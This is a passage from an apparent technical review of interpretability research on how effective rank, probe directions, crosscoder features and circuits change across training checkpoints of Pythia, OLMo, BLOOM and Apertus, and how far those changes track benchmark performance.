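Godey and Artzi later argued in *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) that the bottleneck also makes learning harder. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) explains that passing the errors back through W compresses a signal with one number per vocabulary token into a vector no longer than the hidden state, which loses information. But this compression also happens at every step, so it does not explain why the models get worse only late in training.

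In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) examined the weight matrices inside Pythia's layers. In small models, the effective rank of these matrices kept falling, and the layers' activations took longer to settle into their final form. The researchers call this relation purely correlational, and it concerns how soon a layer stabilises, not how well the model performs.

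### A matched model that does not get worse

Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with 14 million weights to match the smallest Pythia model. The architectures differed only in the order of operations within a layer. Pythia's attention heads and feed-forward network process the same input in parallel, while OLMo's feed-forward network comes after the attention heads. They also trained a version on less text with smaller batches.

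| Model (14 million weights) | Effective rank of W | Loss late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | drops abruptly | rises |
| OLMo, matched to Pythia | no collapse | does not rise |
| OLMo, 8 billion tokens, batches of 32 | falls gradually to a much lower level | does not rise |

A low effective rank is not enough to make the loss rise, since the low-rank OLMo model's loss did not. The matched model's loss did not rise either, even though its hidden state is as narrow as Pythia's, which counts against the softmax bottleneck as an explanation. Godey and colleagues did not claim that every small model must saturate. They had intermediate checkpoints only for Pythia, and they noted that the last-layer hidden states of OPT-125M, another small model, were not strongly aligned.

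Kulkarni and colleagues go further and write that low rank is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to explain saturation. These three runs do not show that it is unnecessary, because that would require a model whose loss rises without a collapse in rank. In the only model that got worse, the rank also collapsed.

Even the evidence against sufficiency is incomplete. The low-rank model trained for about as many steps as the Pythia models, but on far less text. The Pythia models had trained on 8 billion tokens by about step 3,800, well before the small ones started to get worse. If saturation depends on the amount of text rather than the number of steps, the low-rank model may have stopped training too early to show it.

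An abrupt fall in rank could still be a symptom of whatever makes Pythia worse, or part of the cause. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect Pythia's parallel attention. They also found that the largest singular value was much higher in the Pythia model than in their own models. If the loss still rose in a small Pythia model trained with a cap on this value, the spike in W would not be the cause. Training the small model with sequential attention and several random starts would test whether parallel attention is responsible.

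### What happened to the last-layer activations

Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the last token's hidden state at the final layer, as Li and colleagues did. It was higher than the effective rank of the unembedding matrix W, varied much less between models, and had little relation to W's effective rank. We therefore can't assume that a result about the unembedding matrix also holds for activations.

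The raw correlation between this rank and in-distribution loss was +0.77, so models whose hidden states had a higher rank tended to do worse. After a linear regression removed the effects of model size and token budget, the correlation was −0.01. Batch size changed the loss but hardly affected the rank. Strong weight decay raised the rank, but its effect on the loss depended on model size. The rank fell as the loss got worse only when the learning rate stayed high at the end of training.

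The hidden states were somewhat more informative about fine-tuning. Adding their effective rank to a prediction based on model size, compute and token count explained another 7% of the variance in loss on Python code, the largest gain from any geometric measure in the study. On mathematical pages, the gain from effective rank was only 3%.

### Comparing runs and comparing checkpoints

Nearly all of these results compare finished models, but the question here is about checkpoints of a single run. The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose that in one run the effective rank falls from 50% to 40% while the loss falls from 5 to 4. In another run, with different settings, the rank falls from 80% to 70% while the loss falls from 4.5 to 3.5. The loss falls with the rank in both runs, but the finished model with the higher rank has the lower loss.

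The 108 models show that effective rank is a poor way to choose between models trained with different settings. They therefore do not contradict the finding that SciQ accuracy in Pythia rises while the rank of the hidden states first grows and then shrinks. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) similarly found, in 260 finished image models, that the reliability of every measure it tested depended on the architecture and the training objective. Intrinsic dimension was the most reliable.

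The relation might be stronger in larger language models. At 75 million weights, the correlation between the effective rank of W and loss was still −0.48 after adjustment, compared with between −0.26 and 0.02 at the other five sizes. Kulkarni and colleagues think more of their small models trained with batches that were too large, which gave them a high rank and a poor loss. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from only 18 models per size.

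Checkpoints from one run share most settings, but the learning rate still changes on a schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted linear probes for grammar, sentiment and other properties at successive checkpoints, and measured the angle between the probes' directions. The angle grew until about step 2,000, when the learning rate peaked, and later shrank as the learning rate fell. It did not consistently follow the probes' scores, which improved during the large changes early in training but sometimes got worse during the small changes late in training.

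Comparing models that differ only in their random starts avoids confounding by training settings. Van der Wal and colleagues trained ten such models with 410 million weights each, and two had sudden spikes in loss and drops in accuracy. The researchers sorted the checkpoints from all ten runs into five states, using statistics of the weights such as their average size and the spread of their singular values. The eight normal runs went through the states in order. The other two skipped a state and later returned to an earlier one. Their weights began to differ from those of the normal runs long before their accuracy fell.

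When accuracy dropped, the spread of the singular values also fell sharply. Van der Wal and colleagues compare this with the collapse that Godey and colleagues described, but in that collapse the values became less equal as performance fell, so these may be two different failures. The states were also of little use as a warning, because predicting a run's final accuracy from them took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

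## Features and circuits followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

Effective rank does not show which information a model gains or loses. To find out, researchers have followed probe directions, sparse features and circuits through training. These finer measurements mostly show that internal changes continue after the score levels off, though some exaggerate those changes.

### Directions that keep turning

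In an early study, *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) followed BERT's representations through training. They used public checkpoints from five random starts and trained extra models from the same starts to cover the first 20,000 steps, for 290 checkpoints in all. At each checkpoint they fitted linear probes for nine tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. A probe for several classes has several directions, which together span a subspace of the hidden states. The researchers compared subspaces by the angle between them, which ranges from 0° when they coincide to 90° when they have nothing in common.

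The probes' scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of a 2-million-step run. For parts of speech and topics, they were above 90% of their final values by about step 10,000. The probes' subspaces rotated by about 45° between consecutive checkpoints during this rise, and were still rotating by 5 to 20° at the end of training. Models trained from different random starts had similar scores even though their subspaces at the same step were almost unrelated, at more than 80° apart.

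Late in training, the directions turn more slowly than these angles suggest, because the checkpoints are farther apart. The average gap is about 700 steps up to step 20,000, and the gaps are more than 70,000 steps after that. Part of a small angle may also come from fitting the probes, since two probes fitted to the same checkpoint can find slightly different directions.

The plateau in the scores also hides some improvement. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states, counting the bits that describe the probe. For parts of speech, codelength kept falling after the score levelled off, so the labels were still becoming easier to read from the hidden states. A coarse score can make internal change seem less closely related to performance than it is.

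Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found a similar lag in Pythia and OLMo 3. They measured how strongly a model prefers correct word forms, for example "books" to "book" after "I love". In Pythia, this preference levelled off after 1 to 10 billion tokens, but the words' embeddings settled near their final directions only after 100 billion. In OLMo 3, the preference levelled off after 10 to 100 billion tokens, and the embeddings settled after about 2 trillion.

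Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models master word forms before meanings, but their second measure, an embedding's similarity to its final version, does not test knowledge of meaning. This similarity is 1 at the last checkpoint by definition, whatever the embedding encodes. Rotating all the embeddings together would lower it without changing any relation between words. The results show that the embeddings kept changing long after the preference for correct forms had settled.

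### How a crosscoder matches features

Features are hard to match between checkpoints when their directions change during training. Suppose a model marks plural nouns along the direction (1, 0) at one checkpoint and along (0, 1) at a later one. The two directions are at right angles, so comparing them suggests no connection. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint doesn't help, because the resulting dictionaries don't correspond to each other. A crosscoder matches the two directions by using the fact that both are active on the same words.

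Let a_c(x) be the hidden state of checkpoint c on token x. The crosscoder computes a single list of feature activations from all the checkpoints together,

f(x) = σ(Σ_c E_c a_c(x) + b),

where E_c is an encoder matrix for checkpoint c and σ sets negative values to zero. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder matrix, D_c, which reconstructs the hidden state as

â_c(x) = D_c f(x) + b_c.

Column i of D_c is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. In the example, a single plural-noun feature would have the decoder vector (1, 0) at the first checkpoint and (0, 1) at the second.

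Training minimises the reconstruction error, summed over checkpoints, plus a penalty on each feature's activation times the length of its decoder vector. If a checkpoint does not encode a feature, a long decoder vector for that checkpoint only adds to the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it. The lengths therefore indicate which checkpoints encode the feature. With two checkpoints, the usual index is the decoder length for the second divided by the sum of the two lengths. It is near 0 for a feature found only in the first checkpoint, near 1 for one found only in the second, and near 0.5 for a shared one.

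However, the penalty can erase a feature that is weakly present. If a feature has activation 1 and true length a at some checkpoint, and the penalty has weight λ, training finds the length d that minimises (a − d)² + λd. The minimum is at d = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. A weak feature can therefore look absent at one checkpoint and new at a later one, when it has only grown stronger.

### Features behind subject-verb agreement

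Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on pairs and triples of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion weights. They studied subject-verb agreement, for instance whether a model continues "The octopi" with "have" or "has".

They chose checkpoints by plotting accuracy on this task and the similarity of the middle layer's activations between every pair of checkpoints, then looking for marked changes in either. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then stayed flat. They selected the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

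A long decoder vector doesn't mean that a feature matters for the task, so Bayazit and colleagues also estimated each feature's effect on the answer. For a prompt x, let

m(x) = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb).

The indirect effect of a feature, IE, is the increase in m when its activation is set to zero, so a positive value means that the feature helps. They approximated it with gradients, which is faster than deleting thousands of features one at a time. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is

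|IE_c| / Σ |IE|,

where the sum runs over the checkpoints compared. These are some of the values for Pythia.

| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| compound nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
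| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and fragments tend to matter early in training, and features for grammatical classes later. The model is equally accurate at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, which is consistent with most of the important features being shared between those two points. But many others matter at only one of the two, so the model apparently reached the same accuracy with partly different features.

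Taking absolute values discards the sign of the effect. A feature that makes the right verb more likely at one checkpoint and equally less likely at another gets 0.5 at both, the same as a feature whose effect never changed. The crosscoder also misses more of the final checkpoint than of the earlier ones. Replacing the hidden states with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion, so the comparison leaves out some of what the finished model uses.

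To test the index, the researchers deleted the ten most important features one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. For Pythia at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, on sentences with a distracting noun, the ratio of the damage at the two checkpoints had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the relative indirect effect and 0.32 with the relative length of the decoder vectors. But decoder length did slightly better in several OLMo comparisons. The test favored the relative indirect effect, because that measure estimates the damage from deletion and the researchers had used it to pick the features.

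The choice of checkpoints matters more for the question of tracking. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints around jumps in accuracy and breaks in activation similarity, then found that features differ across those points, so some agreement between features and accuracy is built into the design. They acknowledge that this choice can influence the conclusions. Comparing equally spaced checkpoints, including some from stretches where accuracy doesn't change, would show whether features change more at the jumps than elsewhere. This objection applies less to the change in features between 4 and 286 billion tokens, because accuracy was flat, but that interval covers nearly all of training, so some change is to be expected.

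For pairs of languages in BLOOM, Bayazit and colleagues counted how many of the ten most important features for agreement were the same in both. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, this overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens and was much higher at 341 billion. Benchmark accuracy was about the same at 55 and 341 billion tokens, so the increase in shared features came without a matching gain in accuracy. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the other languages, and much of Hindi's overlap came from features for punctuation and parentheses.

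### Thirty-two checkpoints in one dictionary

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided selection by accuracy. They trained a separate crosscoder for each of two Pythia models, one with 160 million weights and one with 6.9 billion, using 32 checkpoints per model. These were every public checkpoint before step 10,000 and 12 more spread over the rest of the run.

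They measure a feature's strength by the length of its decoder vector. To check this measure, they fitted probes at each checkpoint to predict from the hidden state whether a feature is active. The average correlation between probe error and decoder length was −0.87, so features with longer decoder vectors tend to be easier to decode.

Most features followed one of two courses. Some already existed in the untrained network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form at about step 1,000 and peaked at various later points, some abruptly and some gradually. The nearest saved checkpoints are steps 512 and 2,000, so this second group could have begun to form several hundred steps from 1,000. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025), which used sparse autoencoders, also reports clear thresholds in training time and model size at which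 features for semantic categories appear.

Ge and colleagues found that most features, once formed, lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. Eleven of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that forms at that step and never disappears is present at 21 of them, or 66%. The typical feature therefore lasted almost as long as it could. But the crosscoder may be biased towards lasting features, because a feature present at 20 checkpoints reduces the reconstruction error at all of them, while a short-lived one reduces it at only a few.

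They also describe a turning point at step 1,000, when each feature's direction becomes nearly perpendicular to its earlier direction. This measurement covers features that form at about that step. Their decoder vectors are close to zero before then, so the earlier directions may be mostly noise. The slower rotation that follows is better evidence of drift.

The training loss fell fastest before most of the crosscoder's features formed. Ge and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in ordinary text, and found that the models learned both very early. Over the same period, the existing features became more crowded. The researchers measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, and two equally strong features sharing a direction score 0.5 each. The total across features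 fell and then rose around step 1,000, much as RankMe collapsed and recovered on Billa's Pythia prompts.

Features that peaked later were somewhat more complex. A language model rated 100 features for complexity from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a broad theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of peak strength, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Induction features, which respond to a repeated sequence of tokens, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, but induction heads appear in Pythia at around step 1,000. A feature and a head that share a name therefore need not develop together.

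Ge and colleagues linked the features in the smaller model to its scores by estimating each feature's contribution at every checkpoint and then deleting features. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the phrase between subject and verb. The largest contributor shifted among three of the phrase features during training. At checkpoints throughout training, deleting a few tens of features disrupted performance, and keeping only those features restored it. The same was true of a copying task and a task that requires the right name.

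The deletions show only which features the score at a given checkpoint depends on, because the researchers did not change whether or when the features formed. They nevertheless call the result a causal connection between the evolution of features and performance.

### The same algorithm in different heads

The parts that make up a circuit can change in a similar way. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In the task they studied most closely, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The finished models do this in three stages.

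1. Induction heads, together in most models with heads that detect duplicate tokens, register that "John" has occurred twice.
2. A second group of heads uses this to steer the next group's attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

The name-mover heads formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance. Once a model had learned a task, its performance generally stayed the same or improved, but individual heads were much less stable. In the model with 160 million weights, one head in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. In another task, the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt. It relies on successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence.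 The main successor head lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as the behaviour became stronger in a head in the last layer.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm also changed by disrupting each stage of the name task and measuring how much of the total effect on the answer passed through the expected heads. The name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for over 70%, and the earlier stages generally for over 50%. None of these shares shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

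A researcher who followed only the layer-4 head would conclude that the circuit broke down at 30 billion tokens, even though neither the score nor the algorithm did. Whether the internal change tracks performance therefore depends on the level of description. But the evidence for a stable algorithm has limits, because Tigges and colleagues worked out the three stages from finished models and applied their measures only after all the types of head had appeared. A share of 50% also means that other mechanisms could have come and gone. Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more than one solution.

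They also compared the lists of components in each circuit over time. These lists changed less in larger models, but could change substantially even late in training. Some of these changes may come from the search method, which adds the highest-scoring connections until the circuit reproduces 80% of the model's performance. Small changes in the scores can swap connections that matter about equally.

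### Factual recall in OLMo-7B

Recalling a fact is harder than completing a sentence with a name it already contains. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed 160 facts through 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B and its final version. One group of facts mostly concerned places, such as the capital of Canada, and the other concerned people, such as the director of *The Godfather*. Accuracy on the first token of the answer reached 80% after 104 billion training tokens for the first group and 293 billion for the second. For people, the right name was usually among the model's ten most probable tokens by about 270 billion training tokens.

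At each checkpoint, the researchers traced the answer back through the network and kept the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They called a component general if it contributed across whole sentences, and more specialised if it contributed mainly to subjects and answers, to answers for one type of fact, or to the answer for a single fact. Active attention heads increased from 113 of 1,024 at 20 billion tokens to 423 in the final model. Most of the early ones were general, and specialised heads became more common later.

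Hakimi and colleagues report that turnover was fastest among heads tied to single facts. At the last checkpoint before the final model, the heads with this role overlapped with the final set by only 20%. But more than two thirds of training lies between that checkpoint, at 838 billion tokens, and the final model, at 2.7 trillion, so the low overlap is weak evidence of how quickly the heads changed.

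Their figures for successive checkpoints are more informative. From one checkpoint to the next, 95% of general heads remained general, but only 48% of single-fact heads kept their role. Most of the other single-fact heads became inactive or began to serve a whole type of fact.

Heads can easily switch roles under this classification. A head serves a type of fact if its average contribution to the answers exceeds 0.1. For 17 facts with one-token answers, a head that contributes to only one answer averages 0.06 and counts as a single-fact head. If it starts contributing to a second answer, its average rises to 0.12 and its role changes. If it instead stops contributing to its only answer, it may become inactive. Hakimi and colleagues found the same overall trends with other thresholds, but small fluctuations could still produce much of the turnover. They also traced contributions without disabling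 any heads, so it is unclear whether the switches affected the answers.

The feed-forward networks, one in each of the 32 layers, changed roles less often. Many switched from a general role to handling one type of fact at around 146 to 167 billion tokens, and Hakimi and colleagues connect this change with accuracy passing 80%. But the first group of facts reached 80% at 104 billion tokens and the second only at 293 billion, so the timing matches only when the two groups are averaged.

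## OLMo 3 and Apertus: accuracy rises in both, the internal measure moves in opposite directions

Features and circuits belong to particular tasks, but a model's activations might also differ more generally between questions that call for knowledge and questions that call for reasoning. In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) looked for this difference and tracked it through the training of two models. Both models became much better at answering the questions, but the difference shrank in OLMo 3 and grew in Apertus.

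### The mean-shift ratio

For each question, the researchers recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They did this at three places in every layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward network, and the hidden state after the layer has added both, known as the residual stream. At each place they kept the principal directions that carry 95% of the variance and computed the mean-shift ratio,

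R = ‖μ_K − μ_R‖² / (V_K + V_R).

Here μ_K and μ_R are the mean activations for the knowledge and reasoning questions, and V_K and V_R are the variances within each group, summed over all directions. R is 0 if the two means are equal.

Suppose two groups of two-dimensional activations have means (3, 1) and (1, 1), and each group has a variance of 1 along the first axis and 3 along the second. The squared distance between the means is 4 and the variances add up to 8, so R is 0.5. Stretching the second axis until each group's variance along it is 9 leaves the squared distance at 4 but raises the sum of the variances to 20, so R falls to 0.2. A classifier that uses only the first axis still separates the groups as well as before, so R can fall without the groups becoming harder to tell apart. Like effective rank, R can also change while the model's outputs stay the same, if later weights compensate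 for the stretch.

The researchers averaged R over all layers to get one number per checkpoint. Three layers with ratios of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 have the same average as three layers at 0.3, so the average can hide a change in a few layers. This happened in a small pilot in which a finished OLMo model explained its answers. Where R grew most, it rose from 0.193 at the end of the prompt to 0.479 partway through the response, while the average over layers fell.

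### Eighteen checkpoints

The study tested seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and eleven of Apertus 8B on the same 960 questions from ten MMLU subjects, with three separate blocks of 32 questions per subject. It counted five as knowledge subjects (anatomy, clinical knowledge, world history, professional law and astronomy) and five as reasoning subjects (abstract algebra, formal logic, high-school mathematics, college mathematics and logical fallacies). The table gives averages over the three blocks at the first and last checkpoints. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25.

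| Measure | OLMo 3 7B | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, knowledge | 0.283 → 0.585 | 0.260 → 0.621 |
| Accuracy, reasoning | 0.279 → 0.460 | 0.254 → 0.433 |
| R, attention output | 0.197 → 0.123 | 0.174 → 0.235 |
| R, feed-forward output | 0.291 → 0.145 | 0.273 → 0.337 |
| R, residual stream | 0.275 → 0.156 | 0.252 → 0.323 |

At every checkpoint, all of OLMo's answers and at least 99.7% of Apertus's were valid letters, so the gains in accuracy do not come from learning to reply with a letter. Such learning may have affected the scores in Nakagi and colleagues' study.

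In the residual stream, R fell by 43% in OLMo and rose by 28% in Apertus. Someone who studied only OLMo might conclude that models improve as they stop separating knowledge from reasoning, while studying only Apertus might lead them to the opposite conclusion.

However, the two series cover different parts of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and, for the 7B model, training on 50 billion tokens to extend the length of text it can handle. Three of the seven OLMo checkpoints come from pretraining and the other four from the last 2.5% of the tokens, whereas all eleven Apertus checkpoints come from pretraining.

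The two series also start at different points in training. The first OLMo checkpoint, at step 10,000, comes after roughly 42 billion tokens, and the first Apertus checkpoint after 210 billion. Neither series includes the first few billion tokens, when other studies found large internal changes in Pythia and OLMo 2. In OLMo, R rose during midtraining and had no consistent direction in the other two stages, so a different choice of first and last checkpoint could have changed the result. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad treat both curves as descriptions of single runs, because successive checkpoints are not independent observations.

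### Opposite movements within Apertus

The mismatch also appears within a single model. Accuracy and R both rose over the Apertus run as a whole, but they diverged at 12 trillion tokens, when the developers changed the training data.

| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, knowledge | 0.581 | 0.606 |
| Accuracy, reasoning | 0.335 | 0.383 |
| R, attention output | 0.214 | 0.194 |
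| R, feed-forward output | 0.322 | 0.272 |
| R, residual stream | 0.306 | 0.255 |

Each group has 480 questions, so the gains are 12 more correct answers on knowledge and 23 more on reasoning. The knowledge gain is small enough that it could be mostly chance.

According to the technical report *Apertus* (2025), the new mixture contained more strictly filtered web text and a refined set of mathematical pages. The learning rate stayed constant until 13.5 trillion tokens, and the batch size had doubled trillions of tokens earlier. Both settings, which confuse comparisons elsewhere, were therefore stable at this point, so the new data is the most likely cause of both the rise in accuracy and the change in the internal measure. Better mathematical text could plausibly improve the answers and also change the distance between the model's representations of algebra and anatomy, without either effect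 causing the other.

### What the other measures showed

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad also applied four other measures to the same activations. They scored probes by macro-F1, the average of the two groups' F1 scores. A group's F1 score falls when the probe misses its members or wrongly assigns others to it. Guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5. The nonlinear probe can separate the groups with a curved boundary. The silhouette compares an activation's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other, and is higher when the groups are more distinct. These are the values for OLMo's residual stream.

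| Measure | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (macro-F1) | 0.814 | 0.849 |
| Nonlinear probe (macro-F1) | 0.844 | 0.807 |
| Silhouette | 0.188 | 0.114 |
| Effective rank within groups, as a fraction of its maximum | 0.700 | 0.716 |

The linear probe separated the groups slightly better, but the silhouette score fell, meaning the groups became less distinct. This can happen because variance unrelated to the label lowers R and the silhouette, while a linear probe can ignore it, as the stretched axis in the example shows. In Apertus, the linear probe score barely changed (0.790 to 0.795), although R rose by more than a quarter. The nonlinear probe score rose at some of the three places and fell at others, and effective rank stayed between about 0.64 and 0.67.

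At the first checkpoints, neither model did much better than chance. Linear probes already identified the group with a macro-F1 of about 0.8, so they were detecting something other than the ability to answer the questions. The study reports only group averages, though its data could be used to check whether activations changed on the specific questions a model newly got right.

### The prompt gives the label away

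Anatomy questions use different words from algebra questions, so a probe can predict the label without detecting any difference in how the model works. To measure how well the wording alone predicts the label, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad tested five finished models with 7 to 31 billion weights, including later versions of OLMo 3 and Apertus. They used 100 questions from each of 16 MMLU subjects, divided into two groups of eight. They converted the short character sequences in each prompt into 64 numbers, reduced the model's activations to 64 numbers, and trained the same kind of linear classifier on each.

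The text alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.755, and the activations gave 0.773 to 0.825, depending on the model. The activations' advantage was between 0.017 and 0.070, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance in any model. Length is one clue in the text, since OLMo's knowledge prompts averaged 179 tokens and its reasoning prompts 135. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of OLMo checkpoints, also compares its probes with a baseline that uses only single words.

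This comparison explains why probes can succeed on a model that has learned almost nothing about the subjects. It cannot explain why R changed during training, because the prompts were the same at every checkpoint. The models must have changed how strongly their activations reflected the differences between those prompts, which next-token training does not directly require. Learning to answer could even lower R. A model that can answer correctly needs different activations, before it replies, for questions whose answer is A and questions whose answer is B, and this adds variance within both groups. That would fit OLMo, where R fell, but in Apertus, where R rose, something else must have outweighed this effect.

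The result might be different for a label that the model is trained to predict. A language model has to tell likely next tokens apart, but it doesn't have to sort questions into knowledge and reasoning. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) grouped hidden states by the token that comes next. The variance within these groups, relative to the distances between them, fell sharply in larger models and fell further with more training. Lower values were associated with better performance on new text.

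The label is also rough. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats knowledge and reasoning as ends of a continuum, because most tasks need both. For example, a clinical question may require several steps of inference, while a question about logical fallacies may require little more than knowing their names.

Other probing studies have found the same problem with wording and format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test respond overwhelmingly to benchmark-style formatting. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell deductive, inductive and abductive questions apart in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it classified every question correctly. After they removed whatever they could predict from the source dataset, the number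 of answer options and the length of the response, the probe's accuracy fell to about a third, which is chance for three question types.

Each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, so removing the dataset's influence would also have removed any information about the reasoning type itself. That made the drop almost inevitable, so it is weak evidence for Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that the probe had detected only format. A better design would include several tasks for each reasoning type, so that a probe could be trained on some and tested on the others.

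### Shuffling subjects instead of questions

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad built their main test on this idea. They tested whether the knowledge/reasoning division works better than other ways of dividing the same 16 subjects.

1. Label eight subjects "knowledge" and the other eight "reasoning", giving every question the label of its subject.
2. Find the layer and place where R is largest under this labelling.
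3. Train a probe there on some of the subjects and test it on the rest, rotating until it has been tested on every subject.
4. Repeat the procedure for all 12,870 possible labellings. The p-value is the share of labellings that score at least as well as the real one.

Swapping the two names does not change the score, so the real labelling always ties with its swapped version, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/12,870, or 0.00016. The training study has only ten subjects, which gives 252 labellings and a smallest possible p-value of 0.008.

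Choosing the layer again each time matters because, among about a hundred or more places, one may separate almost any two groups fairly well. The real labelling passed this test in all five models, with p-values between 0.0016 and 0.0042, so the probe's success extends to subjects it has not seen. But the text probe also passed, with a p-value of 0.0014.

To show what goes wrong when a researcher shuffles individual questions instead, they split the subjects into two arbitrary groups by alphabetical order. They then probed OLMo 3 in two ways.

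| Unit of the test | Macro-F1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (every subject appears in training and testing) | 0.802 | 0.0001 |
| Subjects (the probe is tested on unseen subjects) | 0.574 | 0.228 |

Alphabetical order is irrelevant to the model, yet the first test makes it look like a firmly established internal distinction. If the probe is trained on questions from every subject, it can use a question's subject to predict its group. Shuffling the labels question by question removes this shortcut, so the probe scores far worse on the shuffled data than on the real data, and the p-value becomes tiny. Because labels are assigned by subject, the 1,600 questions provide only 16 independent examples of the distinction.

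Evidence from other models also favours using the task as the unit of analysis. *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* finds that probe directions are closely aligned within a benchmark, even between models with unrelated architectures, but nearly perpendicular between benchmarks.

### Effects that the study could have missed

The test is not very sensitive because there are so few independent units. Under random labellings, activations often beat text by 0.1 or more by chance, and the 95th percentile of their advantage was between 0.108 and 0.129. A real advantage of 0.1 would therefore have failed even the usual 5% threshold, and the researchers had set theirs at 1%.

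They also tried to remove the wording's influence from the activations before probing. Macro-F1 fell to between 0.613 and 0.698, and no model passed the 1% threshold, although four of the five had p-values below 0.05. Those four results might reflect a weak signal beyond wording, but none stayed below 0.05 after a correction for testing five models. The removal was also incomplete, since a probe could still predict which of the 16 subjects a question came from.

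To find out how large a difference this adjusted test could detect, the researchers planted artificial differences in OLMo's activations. They took two arbitrary groups of subjects and moved their means apart along a random direction. When the means were two standard deviations apart, the test missed the difference in all ten directions they tried. If the activations are roughly normally distributed, someone who knew the direction could have sorted about 84% of the questions into the correct group. At four standard deviations, where that figure would be about 98%, the test detected the difference in five of the ten directions. The comparison with text, when it also had to choose the layer, detected none of the planted differences, even at four standard deviations.

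Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad therefore do not claim that models process knowledge and reasoning questions in the same way, and say that moderate effects remain possible. They do not generalise about training because they followed only one run of each model. The tests on finished models used the layer with the largest R, while the training curves used an average over layers, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

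The choice of layer was also unstable. No model had its largest R at the same place in all three sets of tasks tested. A version of R that allows for unequal variances and correlations between directions was always largest at a different place from the original. In OLMo, for instance, the original was largest at the feed-forward output of layer 3, and the alternative was largest in the residual stream of layer 6, 20 or 21, depending on a setting.

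### Directions that change what the model writes

Comparing group means can still find a direction that affects a model's behaviour. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues examined 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. For a trait such as malice, they had the model continue stories about a character with the trait and stories about a character with the opposite disposition, then subtracted the mean activation for one set from the mean for the other. Both characters faced the same situations, so differences in subject matter could not dominate the result. They then added the resulting direction to the model's hidden states while it wrote about something else.

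Adding the direction made the text more malicious from about 0.22% of the way through pretraining (roughly 13 billion tokens). The earliest usable directions were about 73° from the final ones, yet they still worked when added to the fully trained chat model. Apertus 8B gave similar results.

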